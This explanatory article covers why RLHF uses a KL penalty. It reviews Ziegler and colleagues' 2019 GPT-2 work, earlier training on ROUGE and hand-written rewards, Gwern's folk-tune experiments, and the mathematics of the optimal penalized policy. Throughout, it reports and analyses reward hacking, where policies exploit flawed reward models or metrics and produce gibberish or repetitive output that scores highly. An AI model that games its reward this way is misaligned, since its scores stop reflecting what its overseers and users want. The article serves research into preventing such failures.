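# Degenerate text and the KL penalty in early reinforcement learning from human feedback

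## How is a language model trained on human preferences, and where does the KL penalty enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its text. People compare sample texts, a second network learns from their choices to score text, and the language model then trains to produce high-scoring text. Much of the method's present form goes back to work at OpenAI by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues. Their 2019 paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters.

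A model trained on the score alone can end up writing gibberish. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows as the model departs from the one it started as. This departure is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from statistics. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations use such a penalty.

### Predicting text and maximizing a score

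A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

ρ(x₀ x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. To sample from it, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt x can lead to many continuations y. Here ρ is the reference model, which is the model before any reinforcement learning, and ρ(y|x) is the probability it assigns to continuation y given prompt x.

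Ordinary training adjusts a language model's parameters to make each next token of human-written text more probable. A model can become good at this prediction and still write badly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this objective does not penalize an invented fact more than a poorly chosen synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate bad human writing as well as good.

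In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model samples a complete text, a scoring function r gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. Researchers call the model under training the policy, written π. Training maximizes the expected reward, which is the average of r(x,y) over prompts x and the policy's own samples y. The average does not depend directly on how varied the texts are or how closely they resemble human writing. A model trained to predict text has to spread its probability over the many continuations people write, but if one continuation outscores all the others, a policy maximizes expected reward by producing it every time, however strange it is.

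### From comparisons to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues worked on four tasks. In two of them, the model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and wrote 24 more. Labelers looked for the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarized news articles and Reddit posts.

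For each prompt, the program sampled four texts from the reference model, and a labeler hired through the company Scale AI picked the best. In an earlier version, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy's output changed. Choosing among four also let labelers judge more texts for each prompt they read. The choices were still noisy. Two of the paper's authors agreed on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where random picking would give 25%. Pairs of hired labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries.

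The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x,y), instead of next-token probabilities. Training then minimizes this comparison loss, in which yₖ is the text the labeler chose and the sum runs over all four:

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x,yₖ) / Σᵢ exp r(x,yᵢ) ) ]

Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which is needed if the loss is to be minimized. The fraction, called the softmax, converts four scores into four probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax then gives the first text a 61% chance of being the labeler's choice. If the labeler did choose it, the loss is −log 0.61, or about 0.49; four equal scores would give about 1.39. Training thus raises the score of the chosen text relative to the other three. Stiennon and colleagues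 compared two texts at a time instead of four, and for two texts the same formula depends only on the difference between their scores.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above the reference model's average.

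### Training the policy

The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model and is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between sampling a batch of texts from the current policy and adjusting the policy in several passes over that batch. The adjustments raise the probability of tokens that led to better rewards than expected and lower the probability of the rest. Once these adjustments have moved a token's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further that way brings no gain.

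That limit is separate from the KL penalty of RLHF, though the two are easy to confuse. It compares the policy with the version of itself that wrote the current batch, so it restrains each step but not the total distance the policy moves. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million samples in batches of 1,024, and small steps can add up to a large change over the resulting 2,000 or so rounds. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, but it too measured the change from the previous policy. Keeping the policy near its starting point requires a separate term.

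### KL divergence in numbers

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over texts that the policy itself writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(π,ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a ratio of e, about 2.72.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, one cheerful and one gloomy. The reference model produces each half the time, and the policy produces the cheerful one 90% of the time. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for the cheerful text and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for the gloomy one. Weighting each by how often the policy produces it gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. The KL divergence is zero if the two models are identical and can never be negative, although the log ratio of a single text can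 be.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the reference model's samples instead, and inverting the ratio, gives 0.51 nats for the same pair. Lambert explains that averaging over the policy's samples makes the divergence large when the policy puts much of its probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference model. The divergence grows much less when the policy stops writing something that the reference model would have written. A policy that always writes the cheerful text, and never the gloomy one, has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. If the reference model had given the cheerful text a probability of one in a thousand, the same policy would have a divergence of 6.9 nats.

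There are too many possible texts of 24 tokens to sum over, so the program estimates the divergence from samples. It draws many texts from the policy, computes each text's log probability under both models, and subtracts the other model's value from the policy's. The average of these differences is the estimate.

### The penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the following reward in place of r alone, a device they took from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues published in 2017 and 2019:

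R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The first term rewards text that the reward model predicts people will prefer. The second is the KL penalty, which averages β times the KL divergence over the policy's samples. The coefficient β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts for each nat of divergence.

Splitting the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum of two terms, −β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x). The first is an entropy bonus. It rewards the policy for writing texts to which it assigns low probability, which keeps its output varied. The second rewards texts to which the reference model assigns high probability, and so favors ordinary language that fits the prompt. An entropy bonus alone would reward varied nonsense as much as varied prose.

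To see how β sets the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, suppose the reward model scores the cheerful continuation 1 and the gloomy one 0.

| Share of cheerful texts | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Average of R, β = 1 | Average of R, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
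| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With β at 1, the best policy writes the cheerful text 73% of the time, and a policy that always writes it does worse than no training. With β at 0.1, the best policy almost always writes it. Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the best policy at any β. The penalty doesn't rule out any text, because a large enough score can outweigh it.

In the experiments, β was 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. Because the scores were normalized, each nat of divergence lowered the reward by a tenth of a standard deviation or less. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. At 10 nats, a text from the policy is typically about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, which over 24 tokens is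 a factor of about 1.5 per token.

Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition. The researchers asked people to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the score was never meant to capture everything they wanted from the text.

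### Why training leads away from the labeled text

The second purpose arises because the reward model was trained on choices among texts that the reference model wrote. Its score for a new text much like those is based on many relevant comparisons. It also scores texts unlike any of them, but those scores are extrapolations that the comparison loss did not constrain.

Training moves the policy toward unfamiliar text because PPO raises the probability of whatever scores well. A text can score well because people would like it or because the reward model is wrong about it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Even when the score is right, a policy that has learned to write cheerful continuations no longer produces the mixture of texts the labelers chose from. Training the policy also draws two million texts, while five thousand comparisons cover at most 20,000.

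Machine learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, in which a model is trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimized policy's output. High accuracy on held-out comparisons of the reference model's texts is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's scores will be accurate late in training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises researchers to check whether the policy improves on independent tests as well as under the reward model used to train it.

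The direct remedy is to collect fresh labels. Ziegler and colleagues tried "online" collection, in which people kept judging samples from the current policy and the reward model was retrained 19 times. This made almost no difference on the style tasks, where labelers split 50–50 between the online and offline sentiment models. For summaries, labelers preferred the online model's output on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The exact margins are uncertain because results varied between training runs, which were too expensive to repeat often, but OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), also reports that the offline strategy performed poorly on summaries. A theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), finds that more labels improve the reward model's fit to its training data, while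 labels on texts closer to the policy's own output reduce the mismatch between that output and the training data.

However, labels cost money and take time to collect, and online collection made the 2019 system much harder to build and debug. The KL penalty addresses the same mismatch without correcting the reward model's errors. It lowers the policy's reward as the policy moves away from the original language model, which discourages the policy from producing text that the reward model misjudges.

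When a policy trained on a learned score produces text that no reader would want, what does that show about the reward model that rated the text highly? And if researchers rely on penalizing the policy for straying from the reference model to keep its text readable, what are they conceding about the score?

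## What did text generators write when trained on a reward alone?

Researchers trained text generators by reinforcement learning for several years before they had human comparisons. They used formulas, hand-written rules and existing classifiers as rewards, and some of the resulting text was broken. Other researchers had tried several remedies, including the KL penalty, by the time Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on labelers' choices in 2019.

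### Training on word overlap

Two common rewards were BLEU, a score for translations, and ROUGE, a score for summaries. Both count the words and phrases that a system's output shares with a text that a person wrote for the same input. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. These scores have no gradient to show which small adjustments to the network would raise them, so ordinary training can't use them directly, but reinforcement learning can because it needs only the score.

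Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training a network to summarize news articles. They first trained it to predict human-written summaries word by word, on 287,113 examples from CNN and the Daily Mail. They then trained that network further with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling words from its predicted probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training raised the probability of the sampled summary if it scored higher than the other and reduced it if it scored lower. The third method combined this with the original prediction loss, so training also kept raising the probability of the human-written summaries.

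They then had people rate summaries of 100 test articles. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

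The network trained on ROUGE alone had the best ROUGE scores and the worst human ratings. Its most common fault was a run of short, truncated sentences near the end of a summary. One test article was about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix in Bahrain. The network's summary began with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article, and ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the other two networks' readable summaries scored 41.58 and 44.00.

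The way ROUGE is calculated may explain why fragments can raise a summary's score. Paulus and colleagues used the F1 version, which for single words is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two texts. Adding a word to a summary raises this score, on average, if the word's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a score of 40 out of 100, the chance only has to be above 20%, and "in" or "and" may well meet that. The same rule holds for ROUGE-L, except that the added word has to lengthen the shared series.

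When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. The researchers had also barred their program from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary. That rule blocked most long repetitions, so the ratings may understate how much worse the text would have been without it.

ROUGE is a fixed formula with no learned errors. It measured word overlap correctly in the Button summary, but the summary was bad because word overlap is not the same as good writing. Training on an accurate score can therefore produce broken text if the score leaves out something readers need.

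Adding the prediction loss solved the readability problem in this experiment. The network trained on both objectives had better human ratings and a higher ROUGE score than the one trained on prediction alone, so the reward was useful when something else kept the text readable. This remedy requires a human-written summary for every training article. The KL penalty also favors ordinary language, but it needs only prompts and a frozen copy of the original model.

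### The frozen copy

The frozen copy comes from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) criticized earlier systems, including translation systems that used BLEU as a reward, in which a network was trained on data and then with reinforcement learning, which overwrote what it had learned from the data. Overwriting it is acceptable if the reward describes the whole task, but they argued that hand-written rewards often can't be trusted to do that, and that data alone is also insufficient.

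Melodies illustrate both problems. A network that has learned to predict the next note tends to wander without a theme, and it often repeats the same note too many times. Music theory supplies rules that could correct this, but a melody can follow the rules and still be dull. The researchers therefore kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and trained another copy to maximize this quantity:

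L(q) = E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q, p)

Here τ is a melody, r(τ) is its reward under the rules, q is the network in training and p is the frozen network. The constant c sets the weight given to the rules. Multiplying the expression by c gives the average reward minus c times the KL divergence, and doesn't change which network is best. Ziegler and colleagues later maximized this same quantity, with β in place of c.

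Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning instead of PPO. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much total reward will follow from each possible next note. They compared three versions, two of which used the full KL penalty. The simplest version added log p to the reward, which favors notes to which the frozen network gives high probability, but left out the entropy bonus, the −log q part of the penalty. Suppose the music rules give two notes the same reward, and the frozen network plays one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. The best policy under the simplest version always plays the more likely note, while the best policy under the full penalty keeps the 60–40 split. With the simplest version, the researchers had to add some randomness back after training by sampling notes in proportion to the exponentials of their estimated values.

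Jaques and colleagues also applied the method to molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. Many strings describe no possible molecule, and in some cases as few as 1% of the strings from an earlier system were valid. The researchers compared their method with the pretrained network and with a network trained by reinforcement learning without a prior. They report that people found their method's melodies significantly more pleasing than the pretrained network's, and that a higher percentage of its molecules were valid. The molecules also scored better on similarity to drugs and ease of synthesis.

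The mathematics came from KL control, an older branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a given policy. Jaques and colleagues trace it to work from 2007 onward. Earlier algorithms of this kind measured the policy's distance from its own previous version, as the KL-penalty variant of PPO does, or from a policy that chooses every action equally often. Jaques and colleagues instead measured the distance from a model trained on data, and to their knowledge they were the first to use these methods to improve such a model.

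### Learning from recorded conversations

Three years later, the same lead author moved from melodies to chatbots. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues set up a website where people could talk to more than 40 dialogue models, and collected the conversations over several months. They then computed rewards from how people had reacted, using signals such as positive sentiment in their replies, longer conversations and more words typed. They preferred these signals to explicit ratings because they found that manual labeling did not scale.

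Training used only the recorded conversations, so a new policy could not try out sentences on people and learn from their responses. This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the paper's explanation of the difficulty is a careful early account of why a text generator needs a constraint.

Q-learning updates its estimates by assuming that the policy will next take the action with the highest estimated value. The estimates are fairly good for actions that appear often in the recorded data, but noisy for rare ones, and some of the noisy estimates will be much too high. Taking the maximum selects these overestimates. The vocabulary in this experiment had 20,000 words. If every word were equally good and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be too high by about 4 on average.

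A policy that learns from a fixed set of conversations can't try a word it has overrated, get a lower reward than it estimated and correct the estimate, as a policy that can explore would. Training therefore pushes the policy trained on fixed data toward the words and sentences that the data contain the least information about.

Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty to counter overestimation of future reward. The penalty favors words that a pretrained dialogue model finds likely, and the recorded conversations are likely to contain examples of those words. The entropy part of the penalty is also useful because dialogue models are prone to collapse into a few uninteresting replies. To further guard against overestimation, the researchers ran the network that estimates future reward several times, each time with a different random part switched off, and used the lowest estimate.

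KL control was compared with Q-learning that had no KL penalty, and with a method that draws several candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. KL control did better than the candidate method. When the resulting chatbots talked to people online, they did significantly better than chatbots trained with earlier methods for learning from a fixed set of data.

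A policy trained against a fixed reward model can try any text and receive a score, but no person corrects the scores. Searching for the highest score therefore tends to find texts that the reward model overrates, just as choosing the highest-rated word favors overrated words.

Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty from these two earlier papers, so it can't have been invented in response to the 2019 bug that flipped the signs of both the penalty and the reward.

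### GPT-2 without the penalty

An appendix to the 2019 paper shows what GPT-2 wrote when the researchers removed the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a mock reward because they wanted to test their method on a score they could compute exactly. They trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a book excerpt and GPT-2's continuation, taken together, were a positive review. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1.

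They print two continuations for each of three excerpts from novels. One excerpt breaks off in a sentence about a woman and a man who had given her a great deal. The original model continued it with "had been unable to give it back." The model trained without a penalty continued it with this:

"! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The policy's six printed continuations are identical, even though one follows an excerpt about a character rolling her eyes and another follows one about an exploded aircraft. Evidently this string scored higher than anything else the policy had tried, regardless of the excerpt.

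To counter the collapse onto one string, Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, the usual remedy for a lack of variety, set to keep the policy's output at 30 nats of entropy. The six continuations from this run all differ, but they are gibberish too, and the classifier's score did not fall. One of them contains "Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly", and the words "Love this ride instantly" occur in all six. Several include the fragment "prisingly", apparently the end of "surprisingly".

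Both policies reached an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is a positive review.

This result supports only limited conclusions, because the classifier had learned to sort product reviews into positive and negative and had not learned from human comparisons of texts. Excerpts from novels were already unlike its training data, and strings such as "easily easily easily" were presumably more so. The score was also correct in a sense, since "Love this ride" is positive and the classifier had not been trained to judge coherence.

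The paper contains evidence that this classifier was a poor substitute for readers even with the penalty. The policy trained on the classifier with the penalty wrote readable sentences, but some sounded like reviews. For example, it continued a scene of confrontation by having a character declare "I love this whole room." Labelers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to this one in 77% of contexts.

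Ziegler and colleagues do not print any samples from an unpenalized run against a reward model trained on their labelers' choices. Their appendix therefore shows only that GPT-2 stops writing English when it is trained without the penalty to maximize a sentiment classifier's score, and that an entropy bonus does not prevent this. Other evidence on whether reward models trained on human comparisons fail in the same way comes from the overoptimized summaries of 2020 and from a project that one person ran at home.

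### Folk tunes and one person's ratings

OpenAI released the code for the 2019 experiments that September. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how an independent researcher who writes as Gwern adapted it to folk tunes between November 2019 and January 2020. The tunes were in ABC notation, a text format in which letters stand for notes, so a small version of GPT-2 could learn to write them like any other text. Such models often get stuck repeating a phrase. Gwern expected a reward model to fix this, since a long repetition is about the easiest flaw to detect.

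The procedure resembled OpenAI's on a smaller scale, with Gwern as the only labeler. Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each tune in a pair, chose the better one, and then rated tunes from the new policy after each round of training. Over about 23 rounds, Gwern rated 7,429 pairs (counting each tie twice) and listened for more than 40 hours.

In one early failure, the policy could not learn to write music in ABC notation because OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a period in the right place. The rule existed because the original task called for complete sentences, but ABC tunes seldom contain periods. Every tune received the same score until Gwern removed the rule.

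The later failures look much more like GPT-2's. In many runs the policy collapsed onto highly repetitive tunes, and it usually ended up producing just one. A typical example has a plausible title, a time signature and a key, followed by the same note until the space runs out. Others alternate between two notes or repeat one bar. To save time, Gwern compiled a blacklist of well over a hundred repetitive strings from such tunes, and any tune that contained one automatically lost its comparison unless its opponent was also broken. Gwern remarks in the code that the reward model seemed unable to recognize exact repetition as bad in general. It could learn that one repeated pattern was bad and still give a high score to the next.

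Repetition alone would be weak evidence against the reward model, because language models repeat themselves even without reinforcement learning. The effect of relabeling is stronger evidence. After the policy collapsed onto one tune, Gwern rated many variants of it as losers and retrained the reward model. The next run no longer produced that tune, but after another day or two of training the policy collapsed onto a new one, sometimes only slightly different. Each run thus took a day or more of computing and exposed roughly one mistake in the reward model.

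Training improved somewhat. Early runs collapsed within about 3,000 steps, while later ones sometimes lasted 9,000, and the tunes that wrongly earned high rewards seemed to become more complex. Fresh labels evidently corrected specific errors, but after 23 rounds of them the reward model was still not reliable enough for a run to be left to finish.

For a final test, Gwern stopped the last run at about 7,000 steps, before the expected collapse, and compared its tunes with the original model's without knowing which was which. The trained policy won 93 of the 210 comparisons. An even split would be 105, and chance could easily account for the difference. The result therefore gives no sign that three months of preference learning improved the music. It does not measure how bad the collapsed tunes were, because the policy tested had not yet collapsed.

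Gwern suspects that the reward model had too few ratings, and notes that OpenAI used 60,000 for some tasks. The ratings may also have been less informative than OpenAI's. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to compare continuations of the same excerpt, whereas Gwern compared unrelated tunes, which differ in so many ways that one choice reveals little about any one difference. The automatic ratings may have done harm as well. They made up about 70% of the 25,508 comparisons in the data set, and came from the blacklist and a check for tunes that would not play. The reward model may therefore have learned mostly to spot broken notation. These are one person's explanations for one project, and Gwern did not run the experiments needed to distinguish between them.

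Unlike the gibberish in OpenAI's appendix, these tunes came from runs with a KL penalty. Gwern had loosened the penalty because the original setting seemed to penalize departures from the starting model too harshly for the policy to explore. He lowered the penalty coefficient from 0.15 to 0.02 and raised the divergence target from 6 nats to 25. When the collapses continued, he went back to a stronger penalty like OpenAI's. The runs still collapsed, but abruptly after a long steady period instead of gradually in two stages.

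Gwern's looser target of 25 nats was still stricter per token than OpenAI's target of 6 nats. OpenAI's continuations were 24 tokens long, so 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. Gwern's tunes had 256 tokens, so 25 nats allowed about 0.1 per token. The original target of 6 nats allowed only about 0.02, which may be why it seemed to leave no room to explore. Gwern also had two consumer graphics cards where OpenAI's setup called for eight much larger ones, and cut the number of samples in each PPO batch from 512 to 18, which makes each update noisier. The collapse under the stronger penalty could therefore be partly a failure of the optimization, so it is not a clean test of the penalty.

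## How does the penalty keep the text readable?

Gibberish is extremely unlikely under the reference model, so a policy that writes it incurs a large KL penalty. Whether the penalty is large enough to deter gibberish depends on the coefficient β, the reward model's score for the gibberish and its probability under the reference model. An exact formula for the best penalized policy shows how these three quantities combine.

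### The best policy for a given β

For a fixed prompt x, training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π,ρ)

Now define another policy, π*, by multiplying the reference model's probability of each text by exp(r/β):

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z. When this replaces r in the first formula, the reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving

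J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π,π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, because a KL divergence is never negative. So π* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the result as this identity, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

The best policy is therefore the reference model reweighted by reward. Each extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

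As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit and the model writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with an accurate reward. People would rarely want a language model that writes only one text, even the best one. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty counteracts the tendency to collapse onto one text but doesn't remove it, so researchers have to tune β carefully.

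The multiplication also holds back good text that the reference model rarely writes, because the penalty depends only on probability and an unusual proof can be as improbable as nonsense. *SAGE* (2026) raises this problem for reasoning tasks in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability of a correct solution relative to wrong ones by a factor of only 22,000, so a solution that the reference model finds once in a million attempts remains rare.

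### How protection can fail abruptly

As an invented example, suppose that all the gibberish a policy might write has a total probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ under the reference model and a score of 8, about what the classifier gave GPT-2's gibberish. Ordinary cheerful text has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 3, and everything else scores 0. A probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ is not unrealistically small for 24 tokens, because it works out to about one in 500 per token, whereas tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would each have a probability of one in 50,257.

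Under the best policy, the odds of gibberish against cheerful text are

e⁻¹⁵⁰ exp(8/β) / (0.1 exp(3/β)) = exp(5/β − 147.7)

The gibberish scores 5 points higher, but its log-probability is 147.7 nats lower. The penalty cancels the higher score when β is 5/147.7, or about 0.034.

| β | Share of gibberish under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 10⁻⁴² |
| 0.04 | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 0.035 | 0.8% |
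| 0.034 | 35% |
| 0.033 | 98% |
| 0.03 | all but about 1 in 170 million |

A researcher who lowered β from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.04 would see no gibberish, but at 0.03 the output would be almost all gibberish. Readable samples at one setting are therefore poor evidence that a slightly weaker penalty is safe. The same switch can occur at a fixed β if the policy finds gibberish with a higher score. At β = 0.05, it occurs once the gibberish scores about 10.4.

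The balance point also depends on length, because the penalty adds up over tokens and the score does not. If gibberish were just as improbable per token but 75 tokens long, the limit for the 2019 summaries, its total probability would be about e⁻⁴⁶⁹ and the balance point would be near β = 0.011. The same coefficient therefore protects more against long gibberish than against short gibberish.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best penalized policy gives some probability to every output the reference model might produce, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This is true only in the narrow sense that no such probability falls to zero, since it can still be tiny. At β = 0.03, the policy in the example writes cheerful text once in 170 million samples, which is too rare to be of use to a reader.

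The change is sudden here because there is nothing between cheerful text and gibberish. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyzes a toy case without this gap. The reference model is a mixture of bell curves over points in space, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. As β falls, the center of each curve moves smoothly toward the target. The paper still describes a critical β below which the model collapses toward the target, and finds that this value depends mainly on the width of the curves. Real text presumably lies between the two cases, with some odd but readable sentences scoring better than ordinary prose and worse than nonsense. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), reaches the related conclusion that under common settings, including a weak penalty, the best policy tends to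 concentrate its probability, so training can work as designed and still produce little variety.

### Entropy and likelihood

The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a likelihood part, which favors text that the reference model finds probable. In terms of the divergence:

KL(π,ρ) = −H(π) − E[log ρ(y|x)]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a policy that always writes the same text and rises as the policy spreads its probability over more texts. An entropy bonus rewards only H(π).

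That explains why the entropy bonus did not keep GPT-2's text readable in the 2019 appendix. Its target of 30 nats is the entropy of an even choice among about 10¹³ (e³⁰) texts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ strings of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, so a policy can easily find 10¹³ high-scoring strings that are all nonsense.

Suppose the gibberish in the invented example consists of e³⁰ strings, each with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁸⁰. A policy that always writes the same one has an entropy of 0 and a KL divergence of 180 nats. A policy that chooses evenly among all of them has an entropy of 30 nats, which meets the 2019 target, but its divergence is still 150 nats. The likelihood part still contributes 180 nats, and only the full KL penalty includes it.

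Other ways of encouraging variety have the same limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This removes the pressure toward a single answer, but gibberish that scores highly would still make up a large share of the output. The paper separately keeps the KL penalty to hold the policy near the pretrained model.

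### What ten nats allow

Researchers can also think of the divergence as a budget and ask what a policy can do within it. Take any set of texts that the reference model produces with total probability ε, and suppose the policy produces that set with probability p. Then

KL(π,ρ) ≥ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

The right-hand side is the divergence when each text counts only as inside or outside the set. Differences between the models within either group can only add to this divergence. The two sides are equal if the policy keeps the reference model's proportions within each group.

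With a budget of 10 nats, the policy can write the gibberish in the example up to about 7% of the time. With 6 nats, the limit is about 4%. These limits hold however high the gibberish scores. The policy's average reward can still be far too high if a few texts have enormously inflated scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines these heavy-tailed errors.

The budget protects much less against unwanted text that the reference model sometimes writes. Making an event certain when the reference model gives it probability ε uses log(1/ε) nats, so 10 nats are enough for anything the reference model does at least once in about 22,000 samples, and 6 nats for anything it does at least once in about 400. A language model trained on a large collection of books will produce many kinds of fluent but unsuitable passages more often than that. The penalty can therefore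 exclude most gibberish and still allow a policy to write only insults, if insults score well.

### Setting the penalty in practice

Ziegler and colleagues found that a fixed β did not reliably produce a fixed divergence. Runs that differed only in their random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore let the program adjust β during training with these two formulas:

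eₜ = clip((KL(πₜ,ρ) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + 0.1 eₜ)

The first line computes the gap between the measured divergence and the target as a fraction of the target, and limits it to 20% either way. The second changes β by a tenth of that percentage. With a target of 10 nats, β rises by 1% if the policy has reached 11 nats and by 2% if it has reached 13. An update can't raise β by more than 2%, and at that rate β takes 35 updates to double.

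The switching point in the invented example happens to fall between 0.03 and 0.1, the fixed coefficients used for summaries. But both runs produced readable summaries, and the real balance point for those tasks is unknown.

A target for the divergence makes the failure in the example less abrupt. At a target of 10 nats, the best policy writes gibberish about 5% of the time and cheerful text otherwise, so the controller would keep the policy from writing only gibberish. But the controller also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, so it would reduce β from 0.1, which prevented gibberish entirely, to about 0.0345, which allows some. In a real task, the policy would probably find readable texts with scores above 3 and reach 10 nats by writing those instead.

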